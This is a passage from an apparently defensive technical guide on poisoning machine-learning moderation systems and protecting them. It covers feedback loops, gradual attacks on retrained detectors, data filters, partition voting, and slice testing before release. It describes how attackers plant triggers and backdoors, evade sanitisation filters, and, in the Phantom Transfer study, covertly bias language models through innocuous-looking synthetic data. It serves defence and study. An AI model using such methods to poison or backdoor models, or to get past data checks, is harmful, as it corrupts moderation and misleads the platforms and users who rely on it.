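If the platform stores every post it removes as an example of a violation, the rule gets stronger even though the attacker's share of these examples falls from 60% to 9%. By the third round, the platform has wrongly removed and stored 2,850 posts. Deleting the 300 original poisoned comments would no longer help, because 94% of the remaining examples would still be labeled "violating".

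Appeals add 95 correct labels per round, but the other 855 wrongly removed posts still enter the data as violations. To bring the share below one half in the first round, authors would need to win appeals on 59% of the wrongly removed posts. Random review needs only 100 labels per round and ends the wrong removals after the second round, because the platform no longer trains on unchecked removals.

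A platform could also leave removed posts out of the training data. The share would then stay at 62% indefinitely, because no post with the phrase would remain online to be used as a new example.

### Finding the missing counterexamples

*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes moderation as a repeated choice between removing a post automatically and sending it to a human reviewer. The system gets feedback only when a person reviews the post. The paper recommends balancing reviewers' workload against the value of feedback on uncertain content. This would probably not help with the phrase in the example, because a model trained on 87% violating examples may not be uncertain about it.

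Selecting posts for review by their views has a similar gap. In a simulation of review queues, *QUEST* (2021) chose posts by their type, their views since posting, and whether the classifier's violation score was under a threshold. A post that a confident model removes within seconds would probably have too few views and too high a score to be chosen. The platform therefore has to set aside some reviews for a random sample of confident removals.

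Existing moderation records are a poor substitute for such a sample. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system that sends difficult cases to a panel of community moderators, notes that moderators choose which cases to decide from the queue, so their records may be biased. An unbiased test set would require moderators to label posts outside the queue. Moderators might also defer to the model's recommendation, although some said they decided before looking at it.

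Reviewers can supply better counterexamples if the software lets them say explicitly that the model is wrong. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) first treated videos in which reviewers marked no violation as weak evidence of permitted content, because a violation could be in a part nobody watched. Adding a reject button then provided clean "permitted" labels.

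*Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) demonstrates a classifier that learns which users give unreliable feedback and ignores them in later rounds. This can keep out saboteurs, but it may also exclude people who object to a wrong removal rule, as may reporter scores based on the model's own verdicts.

### Gradual poisoning

Retraining also allows gradual poisoning, in which an attacker submits examples close to what the current model accepts, waits for the next version, and then goes slightly further.

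Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how far such an attack can get against a simple anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags everything else. They extended the analysis in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It averages its training points to find their centre, c, and accepts a new point x if

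‖x − c‖ ≤ r

where r is a fixed radius. Only accepted points enter the training data, so the attacker can't simply submit the forbidden item. The best strategy is to submit points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the forbidden item. Each one pulls the centre slightly that way, and the edge moves with it.

Let D be how far the centre has moved towards the forbidden item, measured in radii. If the detector started with n training points and the attacker has added i more, then

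growing history: D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

fixed window: D = i/n

A detector that keeps every point gives each new one less weight as its history grows. A detector with a fixed window always holds n points and discards one whenever it adds another. With n = 10,000, an attacker needs at least 190,855 points to move the centre by three radii against a growing history, but only 30,000 against a fixed window.

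The growing history also makes the detector slow to adapt when honest behaviour changes, and it offers little protection over short distances. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 real exploits, all within 0.18 radii of the accepted region. Covering that distance takes 1,800 points with a fixed window and 1,972 with a growing history.

Both formulas assume that the detector starts with clean data, and that the attacker knows the detector's current centre and supplies every new point. The fixed-window formula is exact if the detector discards a copy of the current average each time, and holds on average if it discards a random point.

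Attackers rarely supply all the traffic. If each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, the expected movement in the fixed-window case never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. Honest points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved, until the two forces balance. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, with 20% by 0.25, and with 50% by one full radius.

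This guarantee assumes that honest data keep the same average as before the attack and that the detector goes on accepting all of them. The second assumption may fail for the same reason that counterexamples go missing in moderation: once the accepted region has moved, the detector may reject some honest points, which then no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, it returns to a safe earlier state. The limit then becomes

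(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

provided that the honest data are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack. For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this gives 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

On web traffic recorded at a German research institute, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and about 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed in simulations with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

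These limits don't transfer directly to a moderation model, because a neural classifier has no single centre or fixed radius. The analysis shows why limiting a contributor's share of the data can work better than keeping more old data. Like a cap on reports, that limit has to apply within each slice. In the phrase example, the attacker supplies 0.03% of all training data but 60% of the slice. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, a 0.03% share would barely move the centre, while a 60% share could move it by 1.5 radii.

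### Comparing with a frozen reference

A team that compares each new model only with the one it replaces can miss gradual poisoning. Suppose it releases a model every week and blocks any release that raises the share of posts about a religious group that are wrongly removed by more than one percentage point. An attacker who adds one point a week can raise that share from 2% to 22% in 20 weeks, and every release will pass.

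Such small steps are also hard to measure. If the team checks 500 new permitted posts each week and the true error rate is 5%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about one percentage point. A rise of 20 points would be obvious, but only to someone comparing the latest model with a version from months ago.

A frozen reference is a model version that the team has checked thoroughly and keeps unchanged, together with the test examples and its results on them. Kloft and Laskov's D is similar, because they measure it from the original centre, not from the previous one. If the team allows at most three points of change from the reference, the fourth weekly release in the example will fail. Comparing each release with the previous one is still useful for catching sudden changes and finding when a change began.

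The main difficulty is that a frozen reference becomes outdated. In Lu and colleagues' dataset, a policy change gave a fifth of the posts a different label, so a correctly updated model would differ greatly from its old reference. New slang and new kinds of abuse have the same effect. Eventually the team has to replace the reference, but doing so on an automatic schedule would again let an attacker shift the model a little at a time. If the team replaced the reference every four weeks, an attacker could add three points in each period, or 15 in 20 weeks.

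Before replacing the reference, people should therefore examine all the changes since the last one and work out which come from new rules or new language. Keeping the older references also helps, because a reference frozen after an attack began already contains some of the poison, and comparing later models with it will not reveal that part.

### Fast updates and time for checking

Each check on new training data delays the response to new abuse. If a new scam produces 10,000 posts a day and the current model misses them all, each day of checking lets another 10,000 through. But if the platform trains immediately on whatever users report as part of the scam, a company could get a rival's advertisements into the training data by reporting them.

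Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably, and only then training on them. In content moderation, this also requires people to label some of the stored posts, because no one can identify the model's false positives from its own verdicts alone.

The Xiaohongshu case library described earlier similarly holds new cases from live moderation in a temporary store, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). At irregular intervals, moderators audit a sample by comparing the recorded labels with their own judgments under the current policy. Batches with too little agreement stay in the store for correction.

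This kind of audit is much better at catching a generally bad batch than at catching a few planted cases. Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains nine false labels on very similar posts, enough to decide a vote among 16 cases. A random audit of 100 would miss all nine about 39% of the time. If it found one, agreement would still be 99%, so the batch would probably pass unless the auditors looked into individual disagreements.

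Automatically expanding a few submitted examples into a larger training set can multiply a contributor's influence on a safety classifier, as Huang, Chang and colleagues found in *Rapid Poison* (2026). Platforms that do this should count all the generated examples towards the original contributor's limit.

A platform can act on new abuse before training on it, as it can with suspicious messages that users report. For example, a temporary rule could hide posts that link to a scam website and expire after three days unless a person renews it. If the rule is wrong, it causes three days of false positives but no lasting change to the model, provided the platform doesn't use the rule's decisions as training labels.

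### A firewall that filters traffic before learning from it

*WAPP* (2026) measured the benefit and the drawback of filtering live data before learning from it. The study concerns a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks attacks. Most such firewalls look for known attack patterns, but WAPP learns what people normally enter in each form field, such as a username, and blocks anything that doesn't fit. If attacks get into the traffic it learns from, it may learn to accept them.

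Without a filter, very little poisoned data was enough to defeat the firewall. On the username field of a practice website, it blocked all ten test attacks after training on clean traffic. When 0.2% of the training requests were malicious, or about two alongside 990 legitimate ones, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5%, or about five malicious requests, it let through half, and at 1% it let through all of them. The firewall still accepted all the legitimate usernames in the test, so a team monitoring only false positives would not have noticed the problem.

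The researchers then tested seven trust signals. Some excluded requests that the existing firewall had flagged or that the website had answered with an error. Others required at least 50 observations, from at least 50 different internet addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. An optional signal limited the number of requests from each address. The last signal, a frequency floor, let the firewall accept a special character in a field only if the character appeared in at least 90% of the observed entries.

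On a separate dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, using all seven signals reduced the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%. The share of learned rules that accepted at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. The study combines these two measures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

The frequency floor contributed most to the defense. An attacker who used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours met the requirements for varied sources and timing, but the attack's special character never appeared in more than half of the entries. The limit per address made no measurable difference in these tests.

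The filter also made the firewall far too strict. With the default settings, the firewall stopped all the test attacks on the username field even with 10% poison, but it rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On a free-text comment field, it rejected every legitimate test comment. In a further test on usernames, lowering the floor from 90% to 10% removed the false positives, and the firewall still blocked all 13 attacks. However, the poisoning tests covered only floors between 70% and 95%. A floor of 10% would have admitted a character that an attacker had put into half of the entries.

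The experiments used three test applications with artificial traffic, and most of the researchers work for a security company, Cyshield. The results still support three practices that a moderation team could adopt: requiring evidence from many sources over some time before learning from it, trying a new rule without enforcing it, and counting false positives separately from resistance to poisoning.

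The frequency floor, which provided most of the protection, has no good equivalent in moderation. Usernames have a fairly predictable form, but an unusual comment can be acceptable and an abusive one can use ordinary words. The free-text field is the closest to what a moderation model handles, and the firewall let through 30% of the attacks in that field even when it had learned from clean traffic.

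If a moderation team excluded from training everything its current model had flagged, it would discard the examples that could correct the model's wrong removals. If it required 50 different sources before the model could learn that a phrase is harmless, a community of 30 people could never supply enough evidence, but a coordinated group of 60 could.

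## Filtering poisoned data and training that tolerates it

Even with limits on each contributor, some poisoned examples will get into the training data. A platform can try to find and remove them before training, or train in a way that reduces the damage they do. In the earlier slice example, the platform would have to find 300 poisoned comments among a million without knowing which phrase they target. If its filter flagged 1% of the clean comments, it would discard about 10,000 of them.

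### Measuring each example's effect on accuracy

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also designed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It tests each new email before the spam filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing data as a small training set, and 50 as a test set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
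3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test set.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new email if it does too much harm.

The training sets are tiny so that a single email has a visible effect. One email among 21 can change the verdicts on many others, while one among 10,000 hardly changes anything.

Each email in the broad attack contained a whole dictionary. Adding any one of them to the training data reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average. For the 120 ordinary spam messages tested, the reduction was at most 4.4. A threshold between these numbers caught all the attack emails and no others, though Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

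The test misses an attack on a single message because that message isn't in the test set. It would probably also miss the poison in the slice example. The attacked phrase occurs in 0.02% of comments, so there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the 250 test comments in the five draws contains it. A platform could add comments with the phrase to the test set, but only if it already knew which phrase to protect.

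Each new example also requires ten small training runs. These take little compute for SpamBayes, which mostly counts words, but a million comments would need ten million runs, and a neural classifier trained on 20 comments would probably be too inaccurate for the results to be useful.

The same researchers tried leaving the attack emails in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds to fit the shifted scores. The adjusted filter never classified legitimate email as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the data.

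### Removing examples with high training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits an example's label. For a classifier it is usually

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. A harmless comment labelled "abusive" might have p = 0.05 and a loss of 3.0, while an openly abusive comment with the same label might have p = 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. A loss filter trains a model briefly on all the data, ranks the examples by loss, removes those at the top, and trains a new model on the rest.

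Wan and colleagues tested this on the language model they had poisoned with 100 mislabelled examples. To remove half of the poison, they had to discard 6.3% of the training data, or roughly 50 poisoned and 265 clean examples out of about 5,000. A model trained on the remaining data misjudged 35.2% of the texts containing the trigger, compared with 92.8% without the filter, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by 3.0%.

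When the loss is measured matters a lot for filtering. Wan and colleagues measured it after two passes through the training data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned labels too, so the poisoned examples had low loss, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. Before any fine-tuning, the figure was 22.4%. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily tell when to measure the loss.

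The filter also depends on the poison having surprising labels. Openly abusive comments that annotators correctly label as abusive will probably have a low loss from the start.

Wan and colleagues could also reduce the damage by stopping training early, because the model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary examples. After two passes instead of ten, the model misjudged only 21.4% of the texts with the trigger, but its ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. When it trained for all ten passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate, it misjudged 29.9% of those texts and its ordinary accuracy was 8.0% lower. In these experiments, stopping early was more effective than the loss filter and needed less computing, but it reduced accuracy somewhat more.

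### Looking for unusual text

Filters can also look for odd wording by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A jumble of words has a higher perplexity than a conventional sentence.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made this kind of search necessary by designing poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger phrase. They added 50 such examples to the 67,439 used to train a sentiment classifier. The trigger was a film title, so searching the training data for that title would not have found the poisoned examples. The classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive, and its general accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

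When the researchers ranked the training examples by perplexity, someone reading from the top would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples in the first 622, even though many of the 50 were ungrammatical and should have been easy to find.

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can force the defender to discard far more data. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) describes attacks on word embeddings, which represent each word's meaning as a list of numbers based on the words around it. When the attack made no attempt to evade the filter, a defender had to discard the 20% of sentences with the highest perplexity to remove 80% of the poison. Against three versions designed to evade the filter, the defender had to discard between 50% and 70%.

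Attackers can now use language models to write poisoned text, which tends to be predictable. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers meant to poison a language model had an average perplexity of 7.8, while clean answers in the same training set averaged 14.1. A filter that removed the least predictable answers would have removed mostly clean ones.

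### Looking for unusual representations

A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it gives a verdict. Texts that the network treats alike usually have similar representations, so poison might stand out there even if its wording looks normal. The simplest filter of this kind averages the representations of all examples with the same label and removes those furthest from the average. In symbols, an example with representation x and label y gets the score

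‖x − μ_y‖

where μ_y is the average for that label. Other filters split the representations into clusters and look for a suspicious one, or look for directions in which a few examples differ strongly from the rest.

All of these methods need the poison to lie apart from the clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that stronger attacks can break this assumption, for example by placing poisoned examples close to one another. A filter for isolated examples can then miss them because each has plenty of neighbours.

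In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) measured how much an attacker gains by planning for the filter. They tested five filters, including the distance filter above and a loss filter, all set to remove the most unusual 5% of examples with each label. For text, the filters used word counts rather than a network's representations. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters.

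They then designed attacks to get past the filters and added poisoned data equal to 3% of the training set. The error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. For the spam classifier, the poisoned data amounted to about 124 emails.

This attacker had the unusual advantages of knowing the clean training data, the training method and the test set, and of attacking simple linear classifiers. The attack also aimed to reduce general accuracy, which a team would notice. But a defender can't count on an attacker not knowing about a common filter, and the experiment shows why a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the next one.

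Koh and colleagues also found that regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting individual examples too closely, can make a classifier more vulnerable to poisoning. Regularisation limits the effect of any single example, which makes it appealing as a defence, but it also leaves the model less able to fit the poisoned examples. An example that the model hasn't fitted continues to influence its weights during training, as in the formula for a phrase's weight given earlier.

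### Tracing a wrong decision to its training examples

If a platform knows that its model wrongly removes a certain post, it can trace the error to training examples with an influence estimate, which measures how much each example contributed to one decision. The direct method is to retrain the model without an example and see whether the decision changes, but testing a million examples this way would take a million retrainings. In practice, engineers estimate the effect from the direction in which each example shifts the model's parameters during training.

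This is easy to calculate for a simple classifier that adds up the weights of words and phrases. If each word occurs at most once per text, one training step on example i changes the violation score of the post in question by an amount proportional to

(yᵢ − pᵢ) · sᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the label "violating" and 0 for "permitted", pᵢ is the model's current probability that the example is violating, and sᵢ is the number of words or phrases it shares with the post. If the only thing they share is the attacked phrase, harmless comments labelled "abusive" have far more influence than openly abusive ones, as in the earlier calculation of a phrase's weight. The poisoned comments would therefore be at the top of the list.

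Checking examples one at a time can still mislead. In the slice example, 310 of the 500 comments with the phrase are labelled abusive. Deleting one poisoned comment reduces that share from 62.0% to 61.9%, so retraining without it would not change the verdict, and each of the 300 poisoned comments would seem harmless. The platform would have to delete 121 of them together to bring the share below half. It therefore has to use the ranking to choose a group of suspect comments, delete them all, and retrain.

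Wallace and colleagues tried a simpler method of working backwards, which ranks training examples by how close their representations are to those of misclassified test examples. Finding 42 of the 50 poisoned examples this way required reading 1,555 training examples. The perplexity filter required less reading but found fewer poisoned examples. Both this method and influence estimates need a wrong decision to start from, so they help a platform investigate a complaint but can't show that a new dataset is clean.

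### Many models that vote

The filters above provide no guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a way to train on possibly poisoned data that does. The platform doesn't have to identify any poison:

1. Choose a number of models, k.
2. Use a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k groups. The rule may use only the example's own content and label, so adding one example never moves another.
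3. Train one model on each group, without any data from the others.
4. Have all k models judge each new post, and use the verdict with the most votes.

One added or deleted example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models judge a post and 80 vote "violating". If an attacker adds 29 examples and each one flips a different model, the vote is still 51 to 49. With 30, it could be 50 to 50, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the number of additions or deletions that cannot change the verdict is

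⌊(winning votes − losing votes − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing side and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 80 votes to 20, this gives 29 or 30.

Changing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may end up in a different group. Each label an annotator changes could therefore flip two votes. In the 80–20 case, the guarantee covers 14 changed labels, and a fifteenth could produce a tie.

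The guarantee applies to one verdict at a time and means only that the verdict would stay the same, even if the models got it wrong for a reason other than poisoning. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The table shows results for two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The tolerated number is how many examples an attacker could add or delete with the method still guaranteeing a correct verdict for half of the test images. Total training time is the time to train one model on a single graphics processor, multiplied by the number of models.

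| Dataset | Models | Tolerated number | Accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |

For digits, the method tolerated poisoning of about 0.7% of the training set. For photographs, which are harder to classify, it tolerated less than 0.02%. Using more models for photographs reduced both accuracy and tolerance because each model had too little data to learn from.

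Moderation is likely to be more like the photographs, because violations are rare. If a platform divides 500 examples of one kind of threat among 100 models, each model gets five on average, and about four models get one or none. Models with so few examples may vote "permitted". With ten models, each would get about 50 examples, but even a unanimous vote would be safe against only four or five poisoned examples.

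In the slice example, 100 models would be too few to withstand the 300 poisoned comments. If the rule assigned each comment to a model uniformly at random, about 95 of the models would receive at least one poisoned comment. To guarantee a verdict against all 300, the platform would need at least 600 models and a unanimous vote. But the phrase occurs in only 200 clean comments, so most of those models would have no clean example of it in their training data.

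Models that learn from fewer examples would help training tolerate poisoned data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is close to the best possible defence. With 500 examples of a threat, a method that needs 50 to learn could tolerate on the order of 10 poisoned examples, and one that needs five, on the order of 100.

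Starting from a pretrained language model is one way to learn from fewer examples. But if all 100 models start from the same one, poison in its pretraining data reaches all of them, and the guarantee does not cover that poison.

Levine and Feizi's second method is similarly limited because it assumes that an attacker can change only labels. Every model can therefore learn general features from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, the method tolerated 392 changed labels on the photographs at an accuracy of 89.0%. It could suit a platform that is worried about dishonest annotators but trusts the text they label. It would not protect against people who write posts to poison the model.

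Later versions divide the data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern, and gives stronger guarantees than the original method. A platform can then train more models without giving each one less data, but each poisoned example is also used to train several of them.

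Running the models also adds computation. Each one trains on only part of the data, so training 100 need not take 100 times as long as training one, but all 100 have to classify every post. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, that would have meant 50 billion classifications a day.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against poison with no obvious marks. In its attack, described earlier, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The paper concerns language models that answer general questions, not moderation models.

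The researchers had a language model write short answers to the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public training set, and instructed it to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a second language model detected any fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary replies about temperatures, novels or party supplies.

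Other language models trained on these answers often named the target when asked about their favourite leader, religion or country. Models trained on answers written without the instruction almost never did. The effect carried over between models from different companies, though its strength varied unpredictably.

The researchers tried 11 defences based on the data. In some, the defender knew the target and exactly how the attack worked, which made those defences stronger than any real platform could expect. The table shows how often one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target after each of four treatments of the data. The first, deleting a random 10%, is a baseline.

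| Target | Random 10% deleted | Informed language model deletes suspicious answers | Another model rewrites every answer | Classifier trained on known poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The informed language model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A less informed version flagged 7.8% of answers in a clean dataset, so the flags were almost useless as evidence of poison. Four filters that looked for unusual representations also failed, leaving rates between 30% and 82%.

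Rewriting cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets on this model, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the strongest defences as marginal. The apparent increase for the United Kingdom may be partly chance, since each rate comes from 50 questions. Rewriting helped less with the larger GPT-4.1, where it reduced the rate of naming Reagan from 80% to 60%.

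The filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, and an informed language model also removed all 1,035 examples that carried a hidden code while keeping all 1,035 clean ones. The filters failed when the poisoned examples contained no particular word or code to find.

The main reason for caution is that all of the training data was poisoned in most of the experiments. A filter that looks for unusual examples is unlikely to work without a clean majority for comparison, and deleting 6% of such a dataset leaves 94% of the poison. In a backdoor version, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. The attack still survived both rewriting and the informed language model, but someone posting comments could supply only a far smaller share of a dataset.

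A company that sells synthetic training data could supply all of it. A moderation team might buy thousands of machine-written examples of harassment, check that each one is correctly labelled, and find nothing wrong. No one has yet tested whether this kind of poison could make a moderation model more lenient towards one party or religion, and the study did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Still, the possibility is a good reason to ask who produced a dataset, and with which model, even if the data pass every filter.

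### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from tests on different models and attacks, so they do not show which method is best.

| Method | What is guaranteed | Poison in the test and result | Cost in data or accuracy | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on accuracy | Nothing | Caught every email in a broad attack; missed attacks on one message | No ordinary spam flagged among 120 messages | Ten small training runs per example |
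| High loss | Nothing | Removed half of 100 poisoned examples (2% of the data) | 6.3% of the data; 3.0% lower accuracy | A short extra training run |
| Stopping early | Nothing | Same poison; attack success fell from 92.8% to 21.4% | 4.5% lower accuracy | Less than normal training |
| Perplexity | Nothing | Found 18 of 50 poisoned examples | 622 examples to read | One pass with a language model |
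| Unusual features | Nothing | 3% planned poison still raised spam errors from 3% to 24% | 5% of the data | Usually one pass over the data |
| Distance from a known error | Nothing | Found 42 of 50 poisoned examples | 1,555 examples to read | One pass over the data |
| Partition voting | A verdict stays the same if the vote is clear enough | Half of test photographs safe against 9 changes among 50,000 | 70.2% accuracy with 50 models | Every model judges every post |

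Influence estimates are omitted because the compute they need depends heavily on the approximation. The least demanding approximations need little more than one pass over the data for each decision under investigation, while exact retraining is practical only for very small datasets.

### Dialects, slang and new kinds of abuse

A filter set to remove the most unusual 5% of a dataset will remove 5% even if nothing in it is poisoned. If a million comments contain 300 poisoned ones and the filter catches them all, it also discards 49,700 clean ones, or about 166 for each poisoned comment. Because the filter targets unusual comments, the clean ones it discards are likely to include many in rare dialects, with new slang, or about subjects few people discuss.

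The loss can make those comments easier to poison. Suppose the phrase in the slice example belongs to a minority dialect, and the filter removes 40% of comments in that dialect. Of the 200 clean comments containing the phrase, 120 remain, including 6 abusive ones. An attacker whose comments get past the filter now needs 109 comments, instead of 181, to push the abusive share above half. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker might also try to make a filter discard particularly good examples, though they didn't test this.

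A loss filter can also remove the examples that would correct an existing bias. Of OpenAI's 21 examples containing "all immigrants", 17 are violations. Suppose a model trained on them gives any sentence with the phrase an 81% chance of being a violation. The correct label then has a loss of 1.7 for a harmless sentence and 0.2 for a violating one. The filter would remove the four harmless sentences first, raising the share of violations to 100%.

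New abuse looks unusual for the same reason. If the current model gives a new type of scam a 2% chance of being a violation and an annotator correctly labels it as violating, the loss is 3.9, higher than for the mislabelled comment in the earlier example. An automatic filter would discard the scam, although the platform urgently needs examples of it. Stopping training early probably has the same disadvantage, because a model may learn rare honest examples as slowly as it learns poison.

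One remedy is to compare comments only with others in the same dialect or language, so that the dialect no longer counts as unusual. But this makes the groups smaller, so a few hundred poisoned comments could make up enough of one group to look normal. Identifying the dialect automatically is also error-prone, especially in short comments.

Sending suspicious examples to a person is safer than deleting them. In a labelling round of about 2,000 examples, like OpenAI's, checking the most unusual 5% would mean reading 100. The reviewer has to know the dialect or slang, and will still miss poison that is correctly labelled. Reviewing 50,000 comments from a dataset of a million is much less realistic, but the platform could review a sample from each group and look at where the comments came from. A hundred strange comments are more suspicious if they come from accounts created on the same day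 than if they come from people who have used the service for years.

The team should count how much any filter removes from each dialect, language and topic before the platform trains a model on the remaining data. A filter that removes 5% of all examples could be removing 40% of those from one community.

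## Testing a model before release and repairing a poisoned one

No filter catches all poisoned data, so a platform also has to examine each new model before it replaces the current one. If a poisoned model gets through, the platform has to repair it and then correct the decisions it made.

### The golden set

A golden set is a curated collection of examples that a new model must classify accurately before release. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content, chosen to represent what the service receives. Trusted staff should choose and label the examples, and nobody outside the team should be able to add to them, so that outsiders can't poison the test as well as the model. When Kaspersky poisoned its own mail filter, the poison was in the test data too, so the usual performance figures hardly changed.

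A golden set reveals availability attacks well. A spam filter that misclassified a third of legitimate mail, as in the 2008 dictionary attack, would fail almost any sensible test. But the set won't reveal a targeted attack or a backdoor if none of its examples contain the targeted phrase or the trigger.

The test set also becomes outdated. Securelist questions how long such a set can stay current when the distribution of the data changes. The team has to keep adding recent posts, but if it takes them from user reports or the old model's verdicts, outsiders can influence the test again.

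### Error rates by slice

Overall accuracy on the golden set can barely change even when errors on one topic increase sharply, so the team should also measure errors separately for each slice it wants to protect. This can reveal a targeted attack if the team measures the affected slice and the test contains enough examples of it.

Suppose the current model wrongly flags 2% of permitted comments about a religious group, and poisoning has raised this to 10% in the new model. If the team tests n permitted comments, the probability that a model with error rate p wrongly flags exactly j of them is

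P(j) = n! / (j! · (n − j)!) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

With 100 permitted comments, the team would expect about two errors from an unchanged model and ten from the poisoned one. It could decide to investigate if there are six or more. For an unchanged model, the probability of five or fewer errors is

0.1326 + 0.2707 + 0.2734 + 0.1823 + 0.0902 + 0.0353 = 0.9845

so there is a 1.5% chance of a false alarm. For the poisoned model, the same sum with p = 0.1 is 0.058, so the team would notice the change 94% of the time. The table gives the results for other sample sizes.

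| Permitted comments tested | Investigate from | False alarm if the rate is still 2% | Chance of noticing a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 errors | 6.0% | 61% |
| 65 | 4 errors | 4.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 6 errors | 1.5% | 94% |
| 200 | 11 errors | 0.3% | 99% |

About 65 comments are enough for one slice, but a team that tests 100 slices of that size before every release would get about four false alarms each time. With 200 comments per slice, it would get about one false alarm every four releases.

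A random test set of 10,000 comments contains about 100 comments from a slice that makes up 1% of traffic, but only ten from a slice that makes up 0.1%. The phrase in the earlier slice example occurs in 0.02% of comments, 5% of which are abusive, so the test set would contain about two. To get 100 permitted comments with the phrase by random sampling, annotators would have to label

100 / (0.0002 × 0.95) ≈ 526,000 comments

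If the team searches for the phrase first, they need to label only about 105 comments. Testing for false negatives takes more work. Only one in 20 comments with the phrase is abusive, so annotators would have to read about 2,000 of them to find 100 violations.

Much smaller samples are enough to catch extreme changes. If the poisoned model flags every comment with a certain phrase, three permitted comments containing it will reveal the problem, because a model with a 2% error rate would flag all three only about eight times in a million. A team could therefore test thousands of phrases with three examples each, and use samples of 100 or 200 for the groups and topics most likely to be attacked.

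None of this helps with a slice that nobody thought to test. Slice tests also usually miss attacks on a single comment and backdoors with unknown triggers.

### Dark launches

In a dark launch, the current and new models score the same live traffic, but only the current model's verdicts take effect. The team doesn't have to decide in advance which slices of traffic to test, and people need to label only the posts on which the models disagree. (Securelist uses "dark launch" for a release to a small group of customers, which is riskier because the new model's mistakes affect them.)

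Suppose the current and new models both score a million comments, 190 of which are permitted comments that contain the attacked phrase. The current model wrongly flags 2% of these, or about four, and the new one flags 10%, or 19. If the models disagree on 5,000 comments overall, a reviewer who reads 100 of those disagreements at random has only about a one in four chance of seeing any of the 15 additional errors.

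Software can help find them by listing the phrases that are unusually common among the disagreements. This phrase occurs in 0.02% of all comments but in at least 0.3% of the disagreements, which is at least 15 times its normal share. A reviewer would then read the disagreements containing the phrase together. Some phrases will be on the list for good reasons, such as a new policy or the correction of an old mistake.

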